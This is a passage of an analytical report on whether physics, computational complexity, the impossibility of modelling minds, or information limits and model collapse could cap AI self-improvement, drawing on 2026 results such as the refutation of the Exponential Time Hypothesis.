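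The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so AI's share was then somewhere between 3 and 10 gigawatts. A 300,000-fold increase would bring that to at least a million gigawatts, more than 50 times all the energy people now use. The Earth receives far more than this in sunlight, but the solar panels would have to cover an enormous area. The hundredfold increase in AI's share is much easier to imagine because it needs no new energy. These estimates don't account for how quickly industry could build the chips.

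The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so collecting all of it would add roughly another nine orders of magnitude. The gain would be smaller for training a single AI, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly and light takes more than 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. Computers spread around the sun could run huge numbers of separate AI systems, but they could not easily work as one machine.

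### Testing the software figure against GPT-6

The estimate for software is the largest and the least certain. Davidson and colleagues first compared AI training with human learning. Each earlier GPT model used about a hundred times more computation than the last, and if that pattern held, GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so if GPT-6 were as capable as a person for each operation it used, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. They then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain itself, giving a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

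The pattern had already broken with GPT-5, according to Transformer, and the current estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of chips used is consistent with this estimate. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI's president describes the run as the company's first on more than 100,000 chips. They were from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and the performance figures in Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* imply that each can do about 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second, or half that with 8-bit numbers. At a third of their top 8-bit speed, 100,000 of them would take about two months to perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a normal length for a training run, and about 19 years to perform 10²⁹ FLOP.

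A run of 10²⁹ FLOP is still too large for any site that companies expect to have soon. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete 225 GPT-4-scale runs each month by the end of 2027. At that rate, a 10²⁹ FLOP run would take the site about 21 months. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the campuses planned for 2030 could support runs of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

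If the estimate for Astra replaces the old assumption, the gap to human learning shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three. The room for software improvement then falls to between 7 and 13 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 10, and the totals fall by two.

| Source of growth | 2025 estimate (orders of magnitude) | With 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 10 |
| Chip technology up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 6 |
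| Chip production with energy on Earth | 5 | 5 |
| **Total on Earth** | **23** | **21** |
| All of the sun's energy | 9 more | 9 more |
| **Total in the solar system** | **32** | **30** |

This revision is right only if Astra matches a person, operation for operation. If it doesn't, the calculation should start from the compute needed to train a human-level system with present methods. If that were 10³¹ FLOP, four orders of magnitude more than Astra, present methods would be seven orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and software could improve by that much before it even matched the brain. So the more compute AGI would need with present methods, the more software improvements could reduce that requirement.

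Carlsmith's range for the brain makes the gap between Astra and human learning uncertain by two orders of magnitude either way, and estimates of gains beyond the brain are mostly guesswork. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* explains where many of those gains might come from. Language models learn most efficiently when they train on about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. If the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses are its parameters, it would need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data, but at one a second it gets only about 10⁹ in 30 years. By this rule, a smaller brain that learned for much longer could do as well with four or five orders of magnitude less computation. There is also room for gains because people spend much of their lives on things unrelated to their expertise and could be taught better.

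The argument about data is open to doubt because it counts a whole second of sight, sound and movement as one piece of data, equivalent to a fragment of a word. A higher count would make the brain look much less short of data. The rule it uses comes from language models, and Forethought accepts that brains may follow a different one. Forethought's estimate of the gain ranges from tenfold to 100,000-fold. Davidson asked interviewees to guess the gains that fit none of these headings, and he calls that part of the estimate "especially ungrounded" in the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. The three orders of magnitude between Astra and human learning are better supported than the seven beyond human learning.

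### Room for human-level AI

The hardware limits can be compared with Cotra's estimates of what AGI requires. This comparison leaves out all future software progress, including the doubtful gains beyond the brain, and assumes that the largest training run keeps its current share of AI's total computing power.

| Hardware | Orders of magnitude above today | Cotra's estimates within reach |
|---|---|---|
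| Silicon at its limit, with a hundredfold larger share of present electricity | about 4 | Childhood, short horizon, genome and most of medium horizon |
| The same, with solar power across the Earth | about 8 | Long horizon as well |
| Chips near Landauer's limit, with the same solar power | 10 to 12 | Probably evolution as well |

The energy figures start from early 2025, and AI has since used up some of the room for growth they show. Still, physics could keep AI below human level only if three things were all true: AGI needed over about four orders of magnitude more compute than Astra, better software reduced that requirement very little, and the world built neither better chips nor much more solar power. The third could easily happen, but it would be a limit on what people build, which physics calculations can't predict.

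The calculation is even less informative about how capable an AI with that much effective compute would be. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. That amounts to ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and AI has become far more capable over that time. But 21 more orders of magnitude would be about twice as many, and the relation between computation and ability could weaken anywhere in that range.

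If effective compute kept growing at its recent pace of tenfold a year, AI would by about 2047 use up all 21 orders of magnitude of growth that these limits allow. Growth therefore has to slow within about two decades, unless software or reversible computing yields much larger gains than these estimates assume or AI starts using energy from space.

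## Whether hard problems in computer science cap self-improvement

Physics limits how many operations a computer can perform, and computational complexity theory studies how many operations a problem requires. For some problems, that number grows extremely fast as the problem gets bigger. If designing a better AI is one of them, even the roughly 21 orders of magnitude of growth in computing power that physics allows on Earth might bring little improvement.

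### Easy to check, hard to solve

Suppose a host is choosing dinner guests under rules that each mention at most three people. With three possible guests, the rules might be to invite at least one of Ana, Ben and Cleo, to leave out at least one of Ana and Ben, and to leave out Cleo. There are 2³ = 8 possible guest lists, and trying them all shows that two work: Ana alone and Ben alone. With 300 possible guests there are 2³⁰⁰ lists, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking whether any one list obeys the rules is still quick.

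Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. P is the class of problems that a computer can quickly solve. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. 3-SAT is also NP-complete. As the mathematics consultant Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, this means that a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. A problem with this property is called NP-hard, even if it is not in NP.

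Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*), but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*).

These classes describe worst-case complexity, which is how the number of steps needed for the hardest inputs grows with input size. If that growth is exponential, faster computers hardly help. Each extra guest doubles the number of possible lists, so a thousandfold increase in computing power lets exhaustive search handle only ten more guests. The 11 orders of magnitude of hardware growth that physics allows on Earth would add about 37 guests. With the Monien–Speckenmeyer algorithm, a faster method from 1985, each extra guest multiplies the work by only about 1.6, but the same hardware growth would still add only about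 53 guests.

### The case for a barrier

The writer Ramez Naam applied this kind of reasoning to self-improving AI in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, which the essayist Gwern quotes and answers in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam started from computational chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. The work grows steeply with the size of the molecule, and even the fastest and least accurate methods take about N² steps for a molecule of size N. If designing intelligence is similar, Naam argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only about 70% as intelligent as itself.

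The figure assumes that the team has a capability of 1 and can handle design problems with a difficulty of up to 1, while the AI has a capability of 2 and can handle a difficulty of up to 2. Designing a system of capability N has a difficulty of N², so the best system the AI can design has a capability of √2, or about 1.41, which is 71% of the AI's own capability.

The calculation contradicts itself, because by the same rule the team could only have built a system of capability 1, not 2. Gwern's simpler objection is that an AI can always produce a system as intelligent as itself by making a copy.

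Naam's follow-up, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, avoids the contradiction by assuming that a designer of capability 1 can create a system of capability 2. If difficulty grows with the square of the new system's capability, that first design had a difficulty of 2² = 4. The new AI is twice as capable as its designer, so it can handle a difficulty of 8 and design a system of capability √8, or about 2.83, which is 41% better than itself. The next system reaches 3.36, the one after that 3.67, and the series approaches a limit of 4.

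| How difficulty grows with capability N | Next system compared with the AI that designs it, in Naam's first calculation | The same with the corrected starting point | Ceiling, as a multiple of the team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 200% | none |
| N^1.5 | 79% | 159% | 8 |
| N² | 71% | 141% | 4 |
| N³ | 63% | 126% | 2.8 |

Naam's main conclusion, that growth in this model has a ceiling whenever difficulty rises faster than capability, still holds after the correction. But the height of the ceiling depends heavily on the exponent. If difficulty grows as N^1.1, the ceiling is about 2,000 times the team's capability. Complexity theory doesn't give the exponent for designing intelligence, and Naam took his from an analogy with chemistry. Researchers would have to measure whether AI research has diminishing returns this steep.

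A more direct argument, common in online forums, is that a self-improving AI would have to solve specific NP-hard problems, such as arranging the parts of a chip to keep the wires between them short, or training a neural network. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) describes Blum and Rivest's 1992 proof that deciding whether a network can classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, even for a tiny network with two hidden units and one output.

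The most ambitious result of this kind, from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij and colleagues, 2024), is about human-like behaviour itself. The paper describes a hypothetical engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She has to find a program of limited size that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. The paper argues that no quick method can do this in general, given an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. If that applied to real human behaviour, learning from examples could never be a practical way to build AGI.

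Michael Guerzhoy objected in 2024 that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. A method that works "in general" must handle every possible pattern of behaviour, including some far stranger than anything people do. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern, and a learning system whose built-in tendencies suit that structure might learn it quickly. To repair the proof, someone would have to define precisely what makes behaviour human-like and then show that this, too, is hard to learn for the kinds of system people build.

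### Testing the argument step by step

Gwern fills in the missing steps of the argument that complexity will keep AI from mattering much:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
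5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so will all of them together.
8. AI will therefore make little difference in the long run.

The logic is valid, but Gwern considers each of the first five steps questionable or false.

The claim that most tasks are this difficult relies on their hardest cases, which may never come up. Engineers routinely turn practical problems into satisfiability problems like the dinner puzzle and solve ones far too large for exhaustive search. Gwern cites a planning program that took 14.5 seconds to solve a satellite-scheduling problem with almost 20 million variables and 70 million rules. Researchers have also found the shortest possible route through 85,900 cities, even though this task, called the travelling salesman problem,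 is NP-hard.

The same goes for training. Blum and Rivest's theorem applies even to tiny networks, yet companies successfully train enormous ones. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress that the theorem covers only the worst case, so it does not imply that the networks people want are hard to train. A useful network also doesn't have to classify every example correctly.

Approximate answers often take much less computation than perfect ones. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. A chip designer can likewise accept a layout that is very good but not perfect, and Genewein and colleagues list improvements to production chip circuits among AI's existing achievements.

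Approximation also has limits. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does is NP-hard. This is a barrier if P ≠ NP, but it too concerns the worst case, and an AI that designs chips needs good answers only for the chips it designs.

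An agent can also change the task. For example, a warehouse robot may navigate worse than a human worker, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself.

Computational complexity has held back AI research before. In 1973, the Lighthill Report, a British government review, blamed the field's disappointments on "combinatorial explosion", the exponential growth in the possibilities a program has to search. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar argue that such mathematical barriers, along with commercial and technical problems, contributed to the "AI winters", two periods when funding and confidence collapsed. Progress resumed as researchers found methods that reduced these difficulties without removing them. This history is evidence that complexity can stall one approach for years, and a self-improving AI might likewise get stuck until it found a different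 one.

Complexity theory describes how work grows with the size of a problem, so it treats two machines as equivalent even if one is a million times faster. The claim that the best agent can be only slightly better than the rest ignores differences like this, which the theory leaves out. The theory also applies to human brains as much as to computers. People reached human-level intelligence under the same limits, so P ≠ NP gives no reason to expect AI to stop at or below that level. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots would not have to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, but would only need better imperfect shortcuts than people have.

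More resources also help, even when their returns diminish. Naam's model leaves out hardware improvements that the AI does not bring about itself. If ten times more computation let a system handle designs ten times as difficult, the ceiling under quadratic difficulty would rise from 4 to 40. The gain would be far smaller under exponential difficulty.

Small advantages can also have large effects, which undermines the claims about rewards. According to Gwern, the best chess program of 2016 would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but about 99.8% of five-game matches. A modest edge in each decision can make victory nearly certain over a long series of them. Having many copies of a system could also matter, even if each copy were only as good as a person.

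Gwern's reply is a much stronger argument against the conclusion that AI will make little difference than against a ceiling on self-improvement. Self-improvement could stop after a few rounds and still produce systems that win every chess match and do most office work. Gwern argues that wherever the improvements end, they will end above human intelligence, but that assumes self-improvement gets started. The reply does show that a list of NP-hard problems isn't enough to determine how high the ceiling is. As Gwern says, that would take a detailed analysis of how computation produces better algorithms and how those algorithms improve ability at real tasks.

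### Speed limits that fell and speed limits that appeared

Arguments for a barrier often rely on limits that experts believe in but have not proved. Multiplication shows why this is risky. The method taught at school takes about n² steps to multiply two numbers of n digits. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no method could be faster, but a student found one in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. Later methods take only about n log n steps, where log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1.

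Most experts thought that no algorithm could multiply two n-digit integers in fewer than about n log n steps. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes slightly fewer. David Harvey, a mathematician whose work had set the previous record, observes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that most of the remarkable results in OpenAI's release were already expected to be true, but this one was expected to be false.

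Fast multiplication relies on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and has many other uses. The standard method for computing it also takes about n log n operations, which had been assumed to be the minimum. OpenAI's October release included a faster method, though Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls it faster only in a "VERY theoretical" sense. Within seven weeks of that release, on November 24, OpenAI proved that the minimum is about n√(log n) in the standard mathematical model of such calculations.

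The difference between the old method and the theoretical minimum is small. For n of about a million, log n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the old method takes about 20 million operations and the minimum is about 4.5 million, ignoring the constant factors that such formulas leave out. The saving is roughly 4.5-fold, or two-thirds of an order of magnitude. For n of about a trillion, it is still only about 6.3-fold.

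New algorithms may not save any computing time in practice. According to *What AI math is like* (2026), most of the algorithms that AI discovered in 2026 appear to be "galactic", meaning their constant factors are so large that they would be slower than existing methods on any input of practical size.

Matrix multiplication matters more for self-improvement, because it makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n × n tables of numbers. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and many experts came to expect it to eventually fall to 2. In October 2026, OpenAI reduced it to 2.25, and in November it proved that no lower exponent is possible. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the proof even more shocking than the October result, because he had not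 expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 10¹² steps with the ordinary method. An algorithm with an exponent of 2.25 would take about 10⁹, ignoring constant factors. Even if somebody found a practical version, faster multiplication could save only about three orders of magnitude at that size. An exponent of 2 would have allowed four. By comparison, the estimate for all possible software improvements in AI, using 2026 figures, is about ten orders of magnitude.

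The new limit on matrix multiplication does not cap those other improvements. It applies to multiplying arbitrary matrices exactly, but AI designers can use less precise numbers, skip some multiplications or choose a model that needs fewer of them. Genewein and colleagues attribute past gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up, and faster matrix multiplication would be only one such change.

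Some well-studied problems now have almost no room for improvement. One is finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song published an algorithm for it whose running time is proportional to the size of the input. Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Any algorithm has to read its input, so only the constant factor can still improve. The previous best running time exceeded this minimum by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any input people could ever store. An AI that only looked for faster solutions to problems like this would soon run out of improvements, much like Yampolskiy's program that applies the same tricks to its own code.

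### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. In the dinner problem, it means that each extra guest multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor above 1 for the hardest sets of rules. Many other claims about hard problems depend on it.

The hypothesis is false. On October 16, 2026, an internal Claude model found a method for 3-SAT that takes less than exponential time. It worked without human input and wrote about 14 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI published its own proof the same month. Genewein and colleagues list both as "candidate refutations", but the question is now settled. Anthropic has formalised its result in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

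A simplified version of OpenAI's proof, by Shiva Kintali, makes it easier to see what changed. As Cook reports, one can choose any positive number ε, however small, and there is an algorithm that takes at most

C × (n + m + 1)ᶜ × 2^(εn) steps

where n is the number of guests, m is the number of rules, and C and c are constants that depend on ε. With ε = 0.1 and 300 guests, the last factor is 2³⁰, or about a billion, instead of 2³⁰⁰. That would make the dinner problem easy if C and c were small. But they can be so large that they wipe out the saving.

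In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider finds that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could ever store an input of that size. The algorithm therefore makes the dinner problem no easier to solve, even though it refutes one of the most important conjectures about hard problems.

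The refutation matters more for the theorems that relied on the hypothesis. In 2015, for example, Backurs and Indyk showed that counting the edits needed to turn one text of length n into another takes close to n² steps, unless a stronger form of the hypothesis is false. Szeider points out that every lower bound of this kind relies on a false assumption. Some of those bounds may still be correct, but they need new proofs. An argument that AI will run into such a limit is no more certain than the conjecture it relies on.

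### What settling P versus NP would change

The refutation leaves P versus NP open, because the new algorithms still take more steps than any fixed power of n. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the hypothesis was refuted. He raised it to 96% in November, after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day.

That conjecture concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The determinant of an n × n matrix, a standard quantity in algebra, can be computed in a number of operations that grows as a fixed power of n. The permanent has the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. Proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI show that the number of operations needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, which is still far more than the proofs show to be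 necessary.

A proof of P ≠ NP may come soon. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as feeling "in my bones" that one is not far off. But Maier describes three theorems that rule out whole families of proof techniques, and reports on a public project that had 117 AI agents work on the problem. After about 20 hours, they had 457 computer-checked intermediate results but no answer.

A proof that P ≠ NP would hardly change forecasts of self-improvement, because researchers already assume it and everything AI has achieved so far is compatible with it. A proof that P = NP could matter much more. If it led to a practical method, computers could quickly find anything that they can quickly check, including many kinds of design. Basu and Sabin count the design and training of future AI systems among the fields that this could transform. However, the proof might not provide a practical method, just as the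 new 3-SAT algorithms do not.

Genewein and colleagues give computational complexity a minor place. None of the seven potential bottlenecks they list for progress beyond AGI is a complexity limit, though their open questions include how far complexity restricts approximation and prediction. This seems about right, because complexity theorists have proved that some tasks will stay out of reach for any AI but have not yet connected any of those tasks to a level of general ability.

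### The claim that minds cannot be modelled

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the more radical claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, and they say explicitly that this has nothing to do with speed or hardware. If they are right, no amount of computation is enough, so it makes no sense to ask how many orders of magnitude AGI requires.

They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a human mind. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but think it can't be adequately modeled because people and their surroundings are complex systems that keep changing in ways past data do not capture.

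The property Landgrebe and Smith have in mind is called non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round and eventually almost everything.

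Machine learning relies on averages over past examples. A low error rate on those examples guarantees good performance later only if later situations come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith think this condition always fails for human intelligence and the environment it operates in.

They also answer two standard objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They point out that this theorem applies to fixed functions over a limited range of inputs and does not show that training will ever find the right network. The second is that a brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. They respond that even if this is true in principle, nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain, or of everything around the brain that affects it.

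Both answers are reasonable, but they support the argument only against people who want to copy a brain or prove in advance that training will succeed. AGI requires neither, because a system can match people's abilities without reproducing or predicting what any particular person would do. Evolution produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of it, and companies train neural networks without knowing beforehand what the networks will compute.

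The lack of a guarantee also doesn't make success impossible. People have no guarantee that their experience will prepare them for new situations either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. So at least one kind of physical system can do it, and they would need to show why no computer could learn to do the same.

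Landgrebe and Smith's own gamble suggests that acting well in a non-ergodic process can be much easier than predicting it. A player who stakes only a quarter of her wealth in each round multiplies it by 1.125 when she wins and by 0.9 when she loses. Her wealth then typically grows by about 0.6% a round, even though she can't predict the outcomes any better. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is far simpler than a real complex system, where nobody knows the odds. But then the difficulty is in learning the odds, and non-ergodicity alone does not make AGI impossible.

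The paper also argues that high test scores are poor evidence of general ability, because the questions often leak into the training data. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from a widely used programming test, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and signs that models had memorised some of the solutions. This is a good reason to distrust individual scores, but leakage cannot explain results that nobody had found before, such as the 3-SAT algorithm that Claude found a week after the paper's date.

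Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is the kind of orderly system that computers can handle, and that open-ended work among people is different. The poor results on long office projects fit that view. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that models still make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to keep out leaked material. This gradual progress is easier to explain if unfamiliar situations are difficult for AI than if AI cannot cope with them at all.

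## What a system can learn without new information from the world

Even an AI with unlimited computing power could not know what is in a sealed box if nothing it has observed depends on the contents. One argument against self-improving AI starts from this fact. If a system learns mainly from text that it or its predecessor wrote, it receives no new information from the world, so its knowledge should stop growing.

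### The data-processing inequality

This argument relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, write it as

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

Here M is an unknown fact about the world, D is what the system has observed, B is its background knowledge and Y is its output. I(M; Y) measures, in bits, how much the output reduces uncertainty about the fact. The inequality means that processing data cannot add information about the world beyond what the data and background knowledge already contain.

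For example, software can sharpen a blurred photograph enough to make an illegible number plate readable. But if a 3 and an 8 would have left exactly the same pixels, no software can tell from the photograph which digit was there, and a crisp 8 in the sharpened version would be a guess.

The inequality rules out self-improvement in which a system gains new information about the world from its own output. If a model writes a billion pages and its successor learns only from them, the successor cannot learn the result of an experiment that nobody has run, except as far as existing evidence already points to the answer.

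However, a system can still learn more from the evidence it has. Zenil and colleagues imagine a long list of zeros with a single 1 in it. If the list has 1,024 entries, finding the 1 provides 10 bits of information. A system that has time to check only half the entries gains 5.5 bits on average, while one that checks them all gains 10. The list is the same in both cases, so the extra knowledge comes entirely from more computation.

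Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Unlike the information in the theorem, this quantity can grow through computation alone. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An unlimited computer could run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning which shapes appear and how they move, although the rules don't specify those shapes.

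The data-processing inequality applies to people too, so it can keep AI below human level only if AI lacks some information that people get. AI models are trained on far more text than any person reads, but they may lack what people learn by handling objects or working alongside others.

### Model collapse

A model that trains only to imitate its predecessor can at best become an exact copy. In practice the copy is worse, because any finite set of samples leaves out rare things. If something has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each sample, a set of 1,000 samples will probably not include it, and a successor trained only on that set will not learn it. Over many generations, these losses add up to what researchers call model collapse.

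Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write a continuation of each block, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations when they kept none of the original text, but performance got only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of it each time.

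In one example, the ninth-generation model was given a passage about medieval church towers and produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Still, the perplexity before any training on the articles was 115, so by this measure even the degraded models had kept most of what they had learned.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether training on AI-written text does damage by itself or only when the original data is thrown away. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories, and either replaced the earlier data with each model's output or added the output to it. Errors rose in every series where the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell in every series where it accumulated. Making the replacement data sets as large as the accumulated ones slowed the rise in errors but did not stop it.

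They also proved a similar result for a simple linear model. If new data replace the old each round, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times the error after the first. If data accumulate, round i adds 1/i² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error. Accumulating data worked less well for models that generate pictures of faces, which still got worse slowly and lost details such as glasses.

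Researchers disagree about whether keeping real data prevents model collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that some harm generally remains unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero, and *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that some kinds of models collapse badly even when data accumulate. Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under one, any increase in error counts as collapse, while under another the error has to grow without limit. They think the worst predictions depend on deleting all real data after each round, which AI companies have no reason to do, but they take the loss of rare cases more seriously.

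In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each round mixes some real data with the previous round's output. The initial error can disappear even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. If the share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the error eventually disappears. If it falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever.

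Model collapse is therefore a weak reason to expect a ceiling, but a shortage of human text could still slow progress. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion, and people do not write fast enough for many more increases of that size. Synthetic text can add to the supply. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 1,000 models trained on different mixtures of data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy at predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. But rephrased pages alone gave no speed-up, synthetic textbooks alone gave worse results, and the study covered only one round of training on synthetic text.

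### Learning from rules and checkers

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, became better at chess than any person without studying human games. It played against itself, and the rules decided who won. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the rules already determine which moves are good. AlphaZero used computation to turn that implicit knowledge into skill. Zenil and colleagues point out that a loop like this is not truly closed, because the player cannot change what counts as winning. In mathematics, a program that checks proofs serves the same purpose as the rules of a game.

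*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) took this idea much further. One model wrote short computer programs, and another learned to predict their output. Neither trained on any real-world text, images or sound, yet the second model got steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and melodies as the amount of computation increased. This worked because very different kinds of data share general patterns, such as repetition and nesting. The paper did use some real text and DNA to choose the training settings, which let in a little outside information. More importantly, this kind of training can teach general patterns but not particular facts, such as the capital of France.

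AI companies now train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If no attempt succeeds, the model has no correct answer to learn from, a limit that *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

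Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with a small model on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Training raised its score from 10% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but swapped in the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the hybrid of the two models solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%, so training had also narrowed the range of solutions the model produced.

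Those results suggest that the model already had most of the ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that a model can gain new abilities by getting better at the small steps that make up a long solution. For example, if a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will succeed 12% of the time. In effect, the model has gained a new ability just by becoming more reliable at each step.

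### When the checker is weak

If a model also has to judge its own answers, repeated training can eventually make it less accurate. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which one model writes mathematics questions and another answers each of them several times. The system treats the most common answer as correct. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at 43% in the fourth round and fell to 29% by the fifteenth. The number of different correct solutions the model found per problem fell by almost half.

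Wang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in all six methods they followed, including the one from *Absolute Zero* (2025), which checks answers by running code. So besides a reliable checker, the system needs a supply of problems it can still learn from. When they stopped their own version of the loop before the decline and added problems from outside, its average mathematics score rose by another two points. These were small models, so the results do not show where a leading company's loop would stall.

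An outside checker can be useful even if it is imperfect. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on only 500 images of handwritten digits. The model then trained for 40 rounds on its own images, after a checker had removed the bad ones. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. But the paper's mathematical analysis, which uses a much simpler model, shows that the learner eventually converges on the checker's own estimate of the truth, including any errors in it.

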